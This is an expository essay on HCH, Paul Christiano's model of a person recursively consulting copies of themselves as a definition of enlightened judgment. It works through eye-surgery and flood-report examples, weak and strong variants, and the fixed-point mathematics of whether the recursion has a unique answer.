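# Recursive consultation of copies as a model of idealized human deliberation

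## A person who can consult copies of themselves

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in which a person answers a question with the help of simulated copies of themselves. Each copy receives one smaller question and may consult further copies in the same way. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post first published in 2016, Paul Christiano proposed HCH as a precise stand-in for a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what they would conclude about a question if they could think about it as well as they would like. Christiano works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, and he was looking for a definition precise enough to use as a target for an AI system. The underlying problem is an older one from philosophy.

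### Judgment under better conditions

Most people already distinguish between what someone thinks now and what they would think if they were better placed to judge. LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition* gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, so you bring lemonade, because you suppose the friend would ask for it if they knew there was no orange juice. Being better placed can involve more than knowing such facts. Someone set on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization over time. Someone who wants green shoes outlawed, and believes they want this out of goodness of heart, might change their mind after seeing a printout of their own emotions that showed a lot of bitterness.

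In all these cases, a person can be wrong about what they want, but the standard for correcting them is their own. Philosophers have built several theories on this idea. John Rawls and Nelson Goodman described reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches after adjusting general principles and particular judgments until the two fit. John Harsanyi and Peter Railton developed ideal advisor theories, which hold that what is good for someone depends on what a better-informed version of them would recommend.

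The hard part is saying which conditions count as better. "Whatever I would conclude after ten thousand years of thought" does not pick out one conclusion, because no human lives that long and the result depends on how we imagine the human being changed. A thinker with an ordinary memory would forget the early centuries, and giving them a better one requires someone to specify the improvement. Solitude might drive them mad, while company would bring in other people's opinions. The LessWrong entry counts only arguments that do not "hack" the listener's brain, but a thinker left unsupervised for ten thousand years would have many chances to encounter arguments that do. By the end, the thinker may be so strange that the person who started has no particular reason to listen to them.

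Christiano's alternative keeps the large amount of thinking but divides it among many copies of a person, each of whom works only briefly. Defining the result requires specifying who the person is, what state they start in, how long each copy gets and what tools are in the room. These are the conditions of an ordinary working day, and people know fairly well what they are like after one. It is a separate question whether many short days add up to anything like one long reflection. No copy in the tree ever thinks for a long time, so the tree could resemble a ten-thousand-year thinker only in the quality of its answers, and that resemblance is only hoped for.

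### The eye surgery question

Christiano imagines a man named Hugh who has access to a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if Hugh had access to the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

Suppose Hugh wears glasses and is considering laser eye surgery (LASIK). One adviser tells him that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another tells him that within ten years the operation will have saved him more money and time than it took. Hugh does not know enough to choose between them. This example comes from *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a talk by Ought, a research organization that ran experiments on dividing up difficult questions.

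He gives the question to HCH, and a copy of Hugh, called the *root*, receives it. Suppose each copy has one day and an internet connection, and may ask two questions. The root does not know where to begin, so he asks, "What factors should I consider when choosing between LASIK and glasses?"

A second copy receives that sentence and nothing else. He splits the job in two, asking one copy which factors people discuss in the ten most relevant Reddit posts and another which factors the most recent clinical trial covers. Both questions are easy, so these copies read the material and write a line or two without consulting anyone, which makes them *leaves*. One reports appearance, cost and risk of complications. The other reports complications again, and how many patients still need glasses afterwards. The second copy removes the duplicate and sends four factors back to the root.

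The root uses his other question to ask, "How do surgery and glasses compare on these four factors?" The copy who receives it asks one leaf about the ten-year cost and another about the rate of complications. He looks up the fourth factor himself. He can judge appearance without help because he has Hugh's face and cares as much as Hugh does about how he looks. He sends the root a half-page comparison. The root sees that the costs are close and serious complications are rare, but also notices that he can't bear the thought of anything touching his eye. He recommends keeping the glasses.

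That tree contains seven copies. Its *depth*, the number of levels including the root's, is three. Its *branching factor*, the number of questions that one copy asks further copies, is two. The root read no trials or Reddit posts, and each leaf could at most guess from his question that an operation was under discussion.

Ought used the example somewhat differently. In the talk, the workers are outside experts who care only about the score their answers receive, so the subquestions are used to check those answers. Ought calls this factored evaluation. Hugh's copies need no such incentive because each starts the day with Hugh's tastes and aims, but none of them starts out knowing more than Hugh does.

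The definition also has Hugh receive each reply at once, which no real organization could match. Rafael Harth, in a comment on Christiano's post, pointed out that a simulation would therefore have to freeze each copy while the copies below him worked. Harth also noted that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each combination of person and time limit. Hugh with an hour per question and Hugh with a week per question are two different ideals, and they may give different answers about the glasses.

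Under the same post, Richard Kennaway asked why the copying ever stops, since if the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect simulation of Hugh must do so too, and so must the next one. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that Hugh can answer a question directly when he is able to and divide it when it is too complicated. Identical copies can therefore act differently because they receive different questions. Vaniver granted that if Hugh always passes the question along unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and none of them does any work. Whether HCH yields an answer at all thus depends partly on how Hugh handles questions.

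### How the idea developed

Christiano first attempted this kind of definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, published on his blog, Ordinary Ideas, on 21 April 2012. Indirect normativity, a term from Nick Bostrom, means specifying an AI system's values indirectly, "such as by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized ..." (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*), instead of writing them down. Christiano's version gave an emulated human powerful resources and adopted whatever values that human eventually settled on. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible", meaning one that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without caveats.

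Christiano's later essay on Arbital, *Implementing our considered judgment*, replaces the single long deliberation with a web of questions, because the answer to any complicated question depends on the answers to others. The length of a flight, for example, depends on the weather, congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew, which in turn depends on many psychological facts about each member. Since it would be convenient to learn all of those first, Christiano imagines spending a few days on a question with all the normal tools (reasoning, programming, experiments, conversation) and an oracle that immediately gives his considered judgment on anything else he asks. That judgment is whatever he would have written down after spending the same few days on the other question instead. This setup is HCH, although the essay does not call it that, and Christiano also states it as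 an equation that the oracle's answers must satisfy.

Christiano introduced the name HCH in his post of 29 January 2016 and credits the recursive acronym to a suggestion from "Eliezer" (Yudkowsky). On 25 November 2018 he reposted the text on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum as part of a sequence on training methods, and most later discussion refers to the repost. He described HCH as the best precise specification of enlightened judgment he knew of, but said it had "plenty of problems". In a variant on Arbital, *Humans consulting HCH*, he calls it "a pretty problematic model" with few contenders. People now often call the 2016 version weak HCH, to distinguish it from a strong version in which the copies can exchange more than short messages.

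### Definition, target and model of computation

Writers on HCH have used it for three purposes, and it is easy to answer an objection to one with a defence of another.

As a definition of enlightened judgment, HCH has to fit what people already believe about good judgment, for example that it considers more than the most obvious perspective, or that it does not change without new information. Nobody has an example of enlightened judgment to test the definition against. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, a very capable AI should do what people would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. That definition includes the attractive properties but no procedure for reaching them. Christiano defines HCH by a procedure, so he must argue that the results would have those properties.

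Nobody can simulate Hugh perfectly, let alone a billion times, but engineers can try to approximate the tree with an algorithm P that predicts what he would say. Christiano writes HCHᴾ for P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ, so P replaces every copy. He warns that this differs from P's prediction of the ideal tree. HCHᴾ is easier to build, but it will generally predict worse and cannot be more capable than P.

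Iterated amplification approximates the tree through training. A person answers questions with help from the current model, engineers train a new model to reproduce those answers, and the person then works with the new model. Each round in effect adds a level to the tree, along with any errors introduced by the training, and no finite number of rounds produces the unlimited tree.

Finally, theorists can study HCH as a model of computation, much as they study Turing machines. They replace the human with a fixed ability, such as running any polynomial-time algorithm, and ask which problems a tree of such workers can solve. This lets them prove results about the replacement, but not about Hugh, because nobody has a formal description of him.

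This discussion is mainly about HCH as a definition of enlightened judgment. It covers engineering and theory where they help assess whether the definition is good.

### Open questions

The eye surgery tree came to an end, so it had one result. But Hugh might instead have asked whether he would regret the operation, and the copy who received that question might have asked the original one, whether the operation was a good idea. When questions run in a circle, more than one set of answers may satisfy the definition, and Christiano accepts that in such cases specifying the human does not specify HCH.

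People disagree about how much a tree of limited size could do. The commenter cousin_it asked Christiano to consider a tree with ten levels, in which each copy thinks for one day and asks ten questions. That makes a little over 1.1 billion copies and about three million years of labour. Christiano guessed that such a tree was roughly capable of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could pass along references to things they had not read in full, but he said that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it answered that one day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus. Adding more copies would not obviously help if one person has to understand the whole subject at once.

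Hugh's root also relied on copies he could not watch. If a leaf misread the clinical trial, the root could not tell from a half-page summary, and in a tree of a billion copies somebody will misread something. The summary could also have misled him without containing a false statement. Costs and complication rates are easy to pass up a tree because they are numbers, but a dread of surgery is not. In a deeper tree, the summaries might have covered everything except that dread, which decided the case.

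Even if the tree has none of these faults, Hugh can still ask why he should accept its answer as his own, since better conditions for deliberation do not improve everyone's judgment. In the Arbital essay on considered judgment, Christiano concedes that a four-year-old who could consult the oracle about political economy would probably do no better than the child's first reaction. He thinks adults differ because they know to ask how they should approach a question and, given a few days, can use the reply. If he is wrong about that, the four-year-old's failure is strong evidence that the adult will also get the wrong answer, although Christiano still expects the adult's considered judgment to be much wiser than the adult.

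## What each copy receives, remembers and returns

Christiano expects adults to do better than the four-year-old partly because they have a few days to use the oracle's reply. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, which mostly reviews Christiano's ideas, gives each worker only 15 minutes. Hugh can look up a complication rate in that time, but he cannot read a clinical trial carefully, so the two time limits produce very different trees.

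### The conditions in the room

Every copy begins in the state Hugh was in when he was copied, so someone must choose when to copy him. If he has a headache at that moment, all the copies have it too. Hugh can also spend a month beforehand learning statistics and practising how to divide up questions. Every copy then starts out knowing what he learned, and nobody has to write it into a message. A month of study would change Hugh little, but a ten-year course would bring back the problem of deciding which changes to a person count as improvements.

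Working time also limits the size of messages. A copy has to read the question he receives, read the replies to any questions he asks, and write an answer. At 250 words a minute, someone with 15 minutes could read fewer than 4,000 words even if he did nothing else.

A billion copies can use the internet fairly safely as long as they only read it. Ought suggests treating Google and Wikipedia as fixed sources, since they change slowly over the course of a task. Problems arise when copies can affect something outside the room. If they could telephone the eye clinic, hundreds of them might ring at once, each unaware of the other calls, and what the receptionist told one would depend on what she had already heard from the rest. One of Ought's remedies is, in effect, to provide a single telephone that nobody can duplicate, so a copy who hands it to another no longer has it. Another is to rerun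 the whole tree each time the receptionist speaks, with a record of the conversation so far attached to the question.

In the basic version, a copy knows only what his question tells him, so he may not know where in the tree he is. Richard Kennaway raised this issue in the comments on Christiano's post, asking whether the Hugh at level *n* knows that he is at level *n*. Vaniver suggested that Hugh could add a number showing how finely he and the copies above him have already divided the problem, or even the whole chain of questions leading to the current one. A copy who had the chain could notice that he was about to ask something that a copy above him was still trying to answer. But the chain grows with every level, and two copies who receive the same question with different chains may answer it differently.

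Ought proposes that each copy return whatever answer is most helpful to the one who asked. The answer may be a number, a half-page comparison or, as Vaniver pointed out, an admission that the copy made no progress. It may also include a warning about how far to rely on the result.

### Starting fresh every time

In the basic version, a copy works on his question, sends a reply and then ceases to exist, along with his memory of the work. The copy who asked knows nothing about that work beyond what is in the reply. A copy learns of a discovery in another branch only if someone includes it in a reply and someone further up then includes it in a question.

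In Vaniver's example, Hugh cannot prove a mathematical conjecture, but he could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks a copy for each one. The copy asked to prove A finds that he needs Aa, Ab and Ac. A lemma that helps in one part of a proof often helps in others, so, as Vaniver observed, copies may prove the same lemma thousands of times. If every copy asks ten questions, there are 1,000 copies on the fourth level. If each of them needs the same inequality, 1,000 copies on the level below will prove it from scratch.

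This waste does little harm to HCH as a definition. The copies are identical, so if they receive the inequality in the same words and have the same tools, they all write the same proof, and the root's answer is the same as if one copy had proved it for all of them. An engineer would store the first proof and reuse it. Ought calls this caching and treats it as a way to save labour, which does not change what the tree could do in principle.

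But a stored answer helps only when somebody asks for it. Suppose the leaf who reads the clinical trial on eye surgery notices that it excluded people with prescriptions as strong as Hugh's. His question was about the rate of complications, so nobody else in the tree will know of the exclusion unless he thinks to mention it. Or one leaf may correctly report complications per eye and another complications per patient, and the copy who combines the two figures may never notice the difference. Either leaf could have avoided this by asking that copy which unit he wanted, but in the basic version a copy cannot ask questions of the person who consulted him.

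### From a single worker to a tree with pointers

Ought arranges the possible schemes roughly in order of how much they add to a single worker. In the notation used here, H is a worker with 15 minutes, *x* is the task, and *n* is the number of times a scheme may call on H. The simplest scheme, f(*x*, *n*) = H(*x*), is to give H the task and use H's answer unchanged. This works only for tasks that H can finish in 15 minutes.

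The next scheme is a relay. Each worker sees the task, the number of turns remaining and the previous worker's draft, so that three turns give

f(*x*, 3) = H(*x*, 0, H(*x*, 1, H(*x*, 2, "init")))

where the innermost worker goes first and "init" is the blank page he starts from. A relay can go on for a very long time, but each worker has to read the notes and improve on them within his 15 minutes. Recursion replaces the single file of workers with a tree, whose workers share the *n* calls between them. HCH is the case in which *n* has no limit.

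Even with an unlimited tree, sorting a list of a million numbers is difficult because the first worker cannot read the list in 15 minutes, and so cannot pass it on. Ought's solution is the *pointer*, a short reference that stands for something larger, like a sealed envelope with the contents inside. A worker who needs 300 times 5019 can put each number in an envelope and ask the next worker for the product. The next worker may open the envelopes, or send them on unopened with a question of his own. For a book, the first envelope would contain a few sentences and a second envelope holding the rest of the book, and so on to the end. Christiano assumed pointers when he made his guess about reaching general relativity.

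*Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves that, with idealized workers, a tree without pointers can solve every problem solvable in exponential time. It lists the strong version, which has pointers, as able to solve every problem that a computer program can settle.

### Copies who can resume

Weak HCH has recursion but no pointers. Copies exchange short messages that make sense on their own, and each copy answers once. In strong HCH, messages may contain pointers, and Hugh can also ask a copy follow-up questions. Ought calls these follow-up exchanges internal dialog and credits them to Christiano's *Strong HCH*.

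Ought makes follow-ups precise by treating a copy as a series of saved states. Hugh begins with a pointer, @1, to a copy who has received no messages. He sends a question and gets back a reply together with a new pointer, @2, to the copy as he was after replying. Only the copy at @2 remembers the exchange. Hugh can write to either as often as he likes. He might ask @2 to explain a step in the reply, then put the original question to @1 in different words to see whether the phrasing had influenced the answer. He can also send @2 to a third copy, who can then question the copy at @2 directly.

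If Hugh can send follow-up questions and each message gives a copy another day's work, a copy who has answered a thousand messages has been thinking for almost three years. Hugh could put all his questions to that one copy instead of dividing the work among many, which would bring back the single long deliberation that Christiano set out to replace. To keep each copy's deliberation short, the procedure has to limit follow-ups or count them against a fixed amount of working time.

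Saved states are easy to define for a simulation, but people do not have them. Nobody can store a worker's state of mind at noon and restart him from it five times. As Ought puts it, "Humans are not functional data structures." (To change a functional data structure, a program makes a new version and leaves the original unaltered.) Ought's substitute is to save the worker's page of notes and give it to somebody new. Ought prefers to do this even when a worker is only waiting for a reply, because stopping the clock would give him extra time to think. Anything the first worker understood but did not write down is lost. An experiment with real people therefore tests an imitation of strong HCH with this loss built in, which might itself cause a failure.

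In some of Ought's other schemes, workers could overwrite parts of a page, or keep every page open after its question has been answered so that later workers can improve it gradually. A change to one answer then marks the pages that depend on it as out of date. In what Ought calls reflection, a worker can examine the record of the whole tree. The leaf who was unsure about units could look up what the copies above him were trying to do. However, a record of a billion copies' work is far too long for any of them to read, so they would have to divide the job of understanding it, and that may be as hard as the original problem.

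### Two meanings of "strong"

Writers draw the line between weak and strong HCH in different places. Alex Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, describes strong HCH as a version in which copies can talk to one another directly and read and write in a shared external memory. Zhu also warns that most people use "HCH" for the weak version, whereas Christiano by then used it for the strong one.

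The shared memory matters most when a problem takes a lot of learning. Zhu considers whether the HCH of someone who knows no calculus could work out how to build a rocket, and thinks weak HCH would struggle. In strong HCH, the knowledge would build up in the shared memory while each person did small jobs on it, like an ant in a colony it doesn't understand. Zhu admits to being somewhat confused about the details.

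A pointer refers to an envelope whose contents never change, so a copy can affect others only through his reply, and he needs to consider only what would help the person who asked. If he can rewrite a shared memory, he may affect copies he has never heard of, and he can no longer work out what to do from Ought's rule about being helpful. In this report, strong HCH therefore means the version with pointers and follow-up questions but no memory that copies can overwrite, and weak HCH means the version with short, self-contained messages.

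### Judging a 500-page report

Suppose Hugh's town has published a 500-page report recommending a flood barrier, and he wants to know whether the report justifies the expense. It has ten chapters of 50 pages each. At 300 words a page and 250 words a minute, a chapter takes an hour to read and the whole report takes ten. Each copy has three hours, and no message may be longer than 200 words.

On a strict reading, weak HCH fails immediately because the report does not fit into a question. The obvious remedy is to put the printed report in every room and count it as a tool. In the eye surgery example, a copy could likewise mention the ten most relevant Reddit posts without sending them, because everyone had internet access. The root asks ten copies to read one chapter each and say whether that chapter's argument is sound. Their replies total at most 2,000 words, which he reads in eight minutes.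 All ten are favourable, so he concludes that the report justifies the barrier.

But chapter 3 forecasts that the sea will rise by 40 centimetres, and chapter 8 calculates flood damage from a rise of 70. Each chapter looks reasonable on its own, and neither reader had room to list every figure or any reason to single out this one. The root could guard against such conflicts by asking a separate copy to compare each pair of chapters. That takes 45 copies, each reading for two hours, and they would still miss a conflict that appears only when three chapters are compared. A copy who had to read three chapters would have no time left to write.

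In strong HCH, the question arrives with a pointer to the report. The root opens the report just far enough to see the chapter titles and sends each chapter, unread, to a different copy. He asks each copy for a verdict and a complete list of the figures the chapter relies on. Each list may run to many pages, but it comes back as a pointer, so he doesn't have to open it. He sends all ten lists to another copy and asks it to look for contradictions. That copy has others sort the figures by subject, and they find two different figures for sea level, 40 and 70.

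The copy who read chapter 3 still remembers it, so the root now goes back to that copy and asks where the 40 came from. The copy answers that 40 is the forecast for 2060. The copy who read chapter 8 says that 70 is the forecast for 2100, and that the chapter applies it to every year from the day the barrier opens. The report has therefore overstated the damage that the barrier would prevent, and the root replies that the case for the barrier is not yet made.

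This answer is better than the first one but harder to check. An auditor could read the weak tree's ten questions and ten replies, which are all its messages, in fifteen minutes. In the strong tree, he would also have to open ten long lists that the root never read, see how other copies sorted them, and judge replies that depend partly on what two copies remembered.

The extra context also gives a copy more chances to influence others, including in ways that Hugh would not want. Leading someone step by step to a strange conclusion is difficult in 200 words and much easier over 50 follow-up messages. Ought would limit how much of the notes a worker can see at one time. But a copy who remembers what he saw can view one part after another, so this does not limit the total he takes in.

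One of Ought's schemes, meta-execution, addresses this by hiding even the question behind pointers. A copy might see only that the question has a first word and a remainder, and pass both on without reading either. Many copies would then work out together what a single copy ought to do next. This division might protect Hugh from a text that would lead him astray if he read it whole. But a copy who sees one word of an argument cannot tell whether the argument is any good, so the copies in the tree must also combine their work to judge it.

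## Whether the recursion has exactly one answer

Both trees that judged the flood barrier stopped after a few levels. Anyone who knew how each leaf would reply could work out the other replies level by level, up to a single answer at the root. This method needs leaves to start from, and there may be none when the copies' questions run in a circle. Christiano's definition of considered judgment covers these cases too, because it states a condition that a full set of answers must meet, without giving a method for finding them.

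### Christiano's equation

Let J be anything that answers questions, possibly at random. Each time somebody asks a question, J draws a fresh answer from a fixed probability distribution for that question. Rᴶ(Q) is the answer Hugh writes to a question Q after a few days with access to J. Christiano's Arbital essay uses the same Hugh, the same surroundings and the same few days every time, so only Q and J vary. Doing this for every Q turns J into another way of answering questions, Rᴶ. Christiano thinks of Rᴶ as an improved J, since Hugh can always repeat what J tells him and may be able to do better.

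J is Hugh's considered judgment when

J = Rᴶ

which means that Hugh, after consulting J as much as he likes, gives the answers J already gives, with the same probabilities. Suppose J recommends glasses, but Hugh asks J about costs and complications and decides in favour of surgery. Then J is not a considered judgment. Changing J's recommendation to surgery would correct that one answer, but it might alter Hugh's answers to other questions that draw on it, and those would then need correcting as well. A J that needs no further correction is a *fixed point* of the step from J to Rᴶ.

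### Why there is at least one solution

Christiano stores each question and each answer as a computer file of at most one gigabyte. Only finitely many such files exist, so a finite list giving the probability of every possible answer to every question describes J completely. Mixing two possible lists in any proportion gives another possible list, and the set of possible lists includes its own boundary. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule that maps each possible list to a possible list leaves at least one list unchanged.

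The step from J to Rᴶ is a rule of this kind. Hugh can ask J only a limited number of questions in a few days. The chance that he gets a particular series of replies is the product of the chances of the separate replies, and the chance that he writes a given answer is a weighted sum of such products. A small change in J's probabilities therefore makes only a small change in Hugh's. So at least one J satisfies the equation.

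With a single yes/no question, J can be described by one number, *p*, its chance of answering "yes". Hugh's own chance of answering "yes", plotted against *p*, is an unbroken curve that starts no lower than 0 and ends no higher than 1, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two chances are equal. But it may meet the diagonal several times, or run along it, and Brouwer's theorem doesn't determine how many such points there are. The argument also depends on letting J answer at random. If J had to settle on one answer, *p* could only be 0 or 1, and the curve could miss the diagonal at both values.

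### Four ways of using a copy's answer

Suppose Hugh has to say whether the surgery is a good idea, and he puts the same question, unchanged, to one or more copies.

He may distrust himself so much that he always answers the opposite of what the copy says. Then the probability *p* that he answers "yes" satisfies *p* = 1 − *p*, and the only solution is *p* = 1/2. This is true even though no one in the tree answers at random. The copies form an endless chain of alternating "yes" and "no" answers, with either answer possible at the root, and the solution gives each of these two arrangements probability 1/2.

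If Hugh repeats whatever the copy says, the equation is *p* = *p*, and every number from 0 to 1 solves it. This is Vaniver's endless chain, in which nobody does any work. J could answer "yes" always, never, or 37% of the time, and Hugh's answers would match it in each case.

Asking three copies and going with the majority looks more sensible. The majority says "yes" if all three copies do, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Adding these gives

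*p* = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

with solutions 0, 1/2 and 1. The middle solution is fragile. If each copy says "yes" with probability 0.6, the majority of three says it with probability 0.65. One level up, the figure is 0.72, and three levels later it is 0.97. Starting from 0.4, the probability sinks towards 0 in the same way. Voting thus magnifies any slight lean, although no copy in this tree has looked at any evidence about eye surgery.

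Hugh might instead think for himself one time in ten and repeat a copy's answer the other nine. If he says "yes" with probability *a* when he thinks alone, then his overall probability of saying "yes" is *p* = 0.1*a* + 0.9*p*. The only solution is now *p* = *a*, which is no better than Hugh's unaided answer, because every reply began with Hugh or a copy thinking alone, however many copies then repeated it.

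### The exchange between Slepnev and Christiano

Vladimir Slepnev, who comments on LessWrong as cousin_it, raised this problem under Christiano's post on HCH. He thought that the process defining HCH probably has many fixed points and that some might be weird. In one of his examples, HCH answers that God exists but that there is no way to communicate the proof. Any copy who asks gets that reply and, if he has no grounds of his own for rejecting it, passes it on, just as he would pass on "yes" in the case where he repeats everything. (Slepnev's other example was an answer that makes whoever reads it give the same answer again.)

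Slepnev also asked whether an approximation to HCH would lead to the right fixed point. Christiano agreed that there can be several solutions when the questions are not well-founded. He said that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to rule it out, and that he would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

His own design in the Arbital essay, where a prediction algorithm plays the part of J, shows why. The algorithm learns from a log of questions and answers. Hugh occasionally answers a question himself, consulting the algorithm, and his answer goes into the log. If the algorithm always predicts Hugh correctly, it satisfies J = Rᴶ. But suppose Hugh repeats whatever answer the algorithm gives about eye surgery. The logged answer will then match the prediction, whether that was "yes" or "no". An algorithm that predicts either answer is always correct, so more training gives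 no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Questions that get smaller

A set of questions is *well-founded* if every chain of consultation ends after finitely many steps, whatever replies the copies receive. In that case the equation has exactly one solution. Suppose that J and K both solve it. They must agree on the questions Hugh answers without consulting anybody. Now take the questions for which he consults only about questions of that kind. He gets the same replies, with the same probabilities, from J as from K, so J and K agree on these questions too. The same step works for each further level, and since every chain ends, this induction reaches every question.

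Christiano's example is chess. To find out whether White wins from some position, Hugh asks about each position that White could reach in one move. Each copy does the same for the player whose turn it is, and a copy who sees checkmate reports the result. In this way, Hugh's considered judgment about chess can be perfect even if he plays poorly. But pieces can move back and forth until a position recurs. If Hugh overlooks this, the question about that position leads back to itself, and J may give it any value, even though the correct verdict is a draw. He could avoid the loop by asking whether White can win within 50 moves, then within 49, and so on.

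The same thing happens with computer programs. Hugh can find the result of a program that uses at most a gigabyte of memory by running one step and asking a copy for the result of the rest. If the program stops, there is one possible answer. If it runs forever, its state must eventually repeat, because a gigabyte of memory has only finitely many states. Each copy then repeats the next copy's reply, so any answer fits. Since the number of possible question files is also finite, every endless chain in Christiano's version contains a repeated question.

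Richard Kennaway suggested that Hugh resolve to consult the machine only about questions "smaller" than his own, under some ordering in which questions cannot keep getting smaller forever. He thought Hugh would at best get the answer he would have reached unaided, only faster. This would be true if Hugh could do all the copies' work himself, but for chess that would take far longer than a human life.

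Keeping questions well-founded also has a drawback, because some of the most useful ones refer to themselves. A copy who receives "How should I approach this?", the question Christiano counts on adults to ask, could reasonably ask how to approach that question. Hugh needs a rule, such as a countdown, to stop the chain, and then some copy at the bottom has to choose a method without advice.

Christiano also describes a search that uses a loop deliberately. Hugh has to find the best X. He makes his own attempt, then asks J "What is the best X?", which is the question he was given, and keeps whichever of the two is better. Suppose his own attempt succeeds with a small probability *e*. Then J's chance of giving the best X satisfies

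*p* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*

and the only solution is *p* = 1, even if *e* is one in a million. Hugh turns a tiny chance into certainty because, unlike the Hugh who thinks one time in ten, he can recognize the better answer when he sees it. Christiano calls this approach dangerous. The comparison selects whatever looks best to Hugh, so if some worthless proposal would beat every other in his eyes, and he has any chance of thinking of it, the same equation gives that proposal probability 1.

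Christiano is optimistic that enough scrutiny of each step would catch such failures. If it would not, he would consider only well-founded sets of questions, to avoid accidentally starting a powerful search.

### Answers that depend only a little on other answers

In the search for the best X, the question leads back to itself and yet the equation has one solution. Another condition explains this. Measure how far apart J and K are by the greatest difference between the probabilities they give to any answer, or group of answers, on any question. Suppose that Hugh's answers always end up closer together than the replies he was given, by at least some fixed factor *c* below 1:

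distance(Rᴶ, Rᴷ) ≤ *c* × distance(J, K)

A rule like this is a *contraction*, so it cannot have two fixed points. If J and K both solved the equation, Rᴶ would equal J and Rᴷ would equal K. The distance between J and K would then be at most *c* times itself, so it must be zero.

Probability theorists study equations of the same form, in which a parent's value depends on the values of its children and all of them follow the same distribution. Aldous and Bandyopadhyay (2005) state the standard result in *A survey of max-type recursive distributional equations*. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying the rule repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. In HCH, replacing everybody at the *n*th level below the root with arbitrary answers therefore shifts the root's probabilities by at most *cⁿ*. When Hugh thinks for himself one time in ten, *c* is 0.9, and the effect falls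 below one per cent after 44 levels.

Hugh can roughly check the condition by counting his questions. If he asks at most *k* questions, and changing any one reply would shift the probabilities of his final answer by at most *s*, then *c* is at most *k* times *s*. If he asks ten questions, for example, the condition holds as long as changing any one reply would shift those probabilities by less than a tenth.

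Useful consultation often fails this test. In chess, a single changed reply can turn a win into a loss. A proof that rests on three lemmas fails if any of them is false. Hugh consults copies about the points he cannot settle himself, so his answer should depend heavily on what they tell him.

A mixture of voting and independent thought shows what uniqueness can cost. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" and Hugh finds it 60 per cent of the time when he thinks alone. He does that one time in ten, and otherwise goes with the majority of three copies. Then

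*p* = 0.06 + 0.9(3*p*² − 2*p*³)

which has three solutions, at about 0.07, 0.47 and 0.95. In the best of them, the copies outvote one another's mistakes and do far better than Hugh alone. In the worst, they outvote one another's correct answers and do far worse. Both are equally good solutions of J = Rᴶ.

For this mixture to be a contraction, Hugh must think for himself more than a third of the time. If he does so half the time, the only remaining solution is about 0.68, slightly better than his unaided 0.60. This eliminates both the solution in which he is almost always wrong and the one in which he is almost always right.

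### Trees that may never end

Whether a copy consults anyone can itself be a matter of chance, and then so is whether the tree ends. Mathematicians call such a tree a branching process, and the Victorians used one to study how surnames die out. Suppose a copy asks two questions with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4. Let *q* be the chance that the tree below him, including himself, is finite. It is finite if he asks nothing, or if he asks two questions and both of the trees they start are finite, so

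*q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*²

This equation has two solutions, 2/3 and 1. The true chance that the tree ends is 2/3, so one tree in three goes on forever. The chance that it ends within one level is 0.4, and for two, three, four and five levels the chances are 0.50, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60. With more levels, the chance keeps rising towards 2/3 without passing it.

If a copy asks two questions with probability 0.4 instead, the equation becomes *q* = 0.6 + 0.4*q*². Its solutions are 1 and 1.5. A probability can't exceed 1, so *q* is 1 and the tree is certain to end, with five copies on average. These trees can go on forever only if each copy asks more than one question on average. The average is 1.2 in the first tree and 0.8 in this one.

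A tree that is certain to end has one solution, even if questions repeat, because two solutions can differ at the root only if the tree never ends, which has probability zero. For example, the Hugh who thinks for himself one time in ten always passes on the same question, but the chain always stops, after ten copies on average. Aldous and Bandyopadhyay make the same point about trees in general, and warn that when a tree can be infinite, what happens at its "boundary", infinitely far from the root, may allow more than one solution.

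For example, suppose that in the 0.6 tree every leaf finds nothing wrong with the surgery and says "yes", and a copy who asks two questions says "yes" only if both replies are "yes". The chance *p* of "yes" at the root then satisfies *p* = 0.4 + 0.6*p*², which again has the solutions 2/3 and 1. Every finite tree gives "yes", so the solutions differ only over the third of trees that never end, which count as "no" if *p* is 2/3 and as "yes" if *p* is 1. Under the 2/3 solution, Hugh has a one in three chance of hearing that the surgery is a bad idea, even though no copy has found anything wrong with it.

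Some solutions do not match any way of sorting the trees. Johnson, Podder and Skerman (2018), in *Random tree recursions*, studied a rule that amounts to Hugh saying "yes" if and only if at least two of his copies do, with the number of copies varying at random (a Poisson distribution). If he consults fewer than about 3.35 copies on average, the only solution is that nobody ever says "yes". Above that average, there are three solutions. The largest is the chance that the tree contains an endless tree, starting from the root, in which everyone has two copies below him. The smallest is zero, which corresponds to counting every tree as a "no". Joel Spencer had asked what the middle one represents, and Johnson and colleagues proved that no property of trees both obeys the rule and has that probability. Under such a solution, which they call rogue, even somebody who could inspect the entire infinite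 tree would not know what the root will say.

The solution at 1/2 in the three-copy vote has the same defect. All the copies act alike, so nothing in the tree could make the root answer "yes" on one occasion and "no" on another. *Minimax functions on Galton-Watson trees* (2018) shows that, for a related family of random trees, the tree roughly determines the root's value at the stable fixed points, meaning those that a small disturbance does not upset. In the vote, 0 and 1 are stable and 1/2 is not. *Dynamics and Endogeny for recursive processes on trees* gives an exact threshold for trees in which every parent has two children. The tree determines the root's value when 2*ρ* is below 1 but not when it is above 1, where *ρ* measures, roughly, how strongly a difference in one child's value carries over to the parent. Above the threshold, some of the randomness comes from the boundary of the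 tree rather than from inside it.

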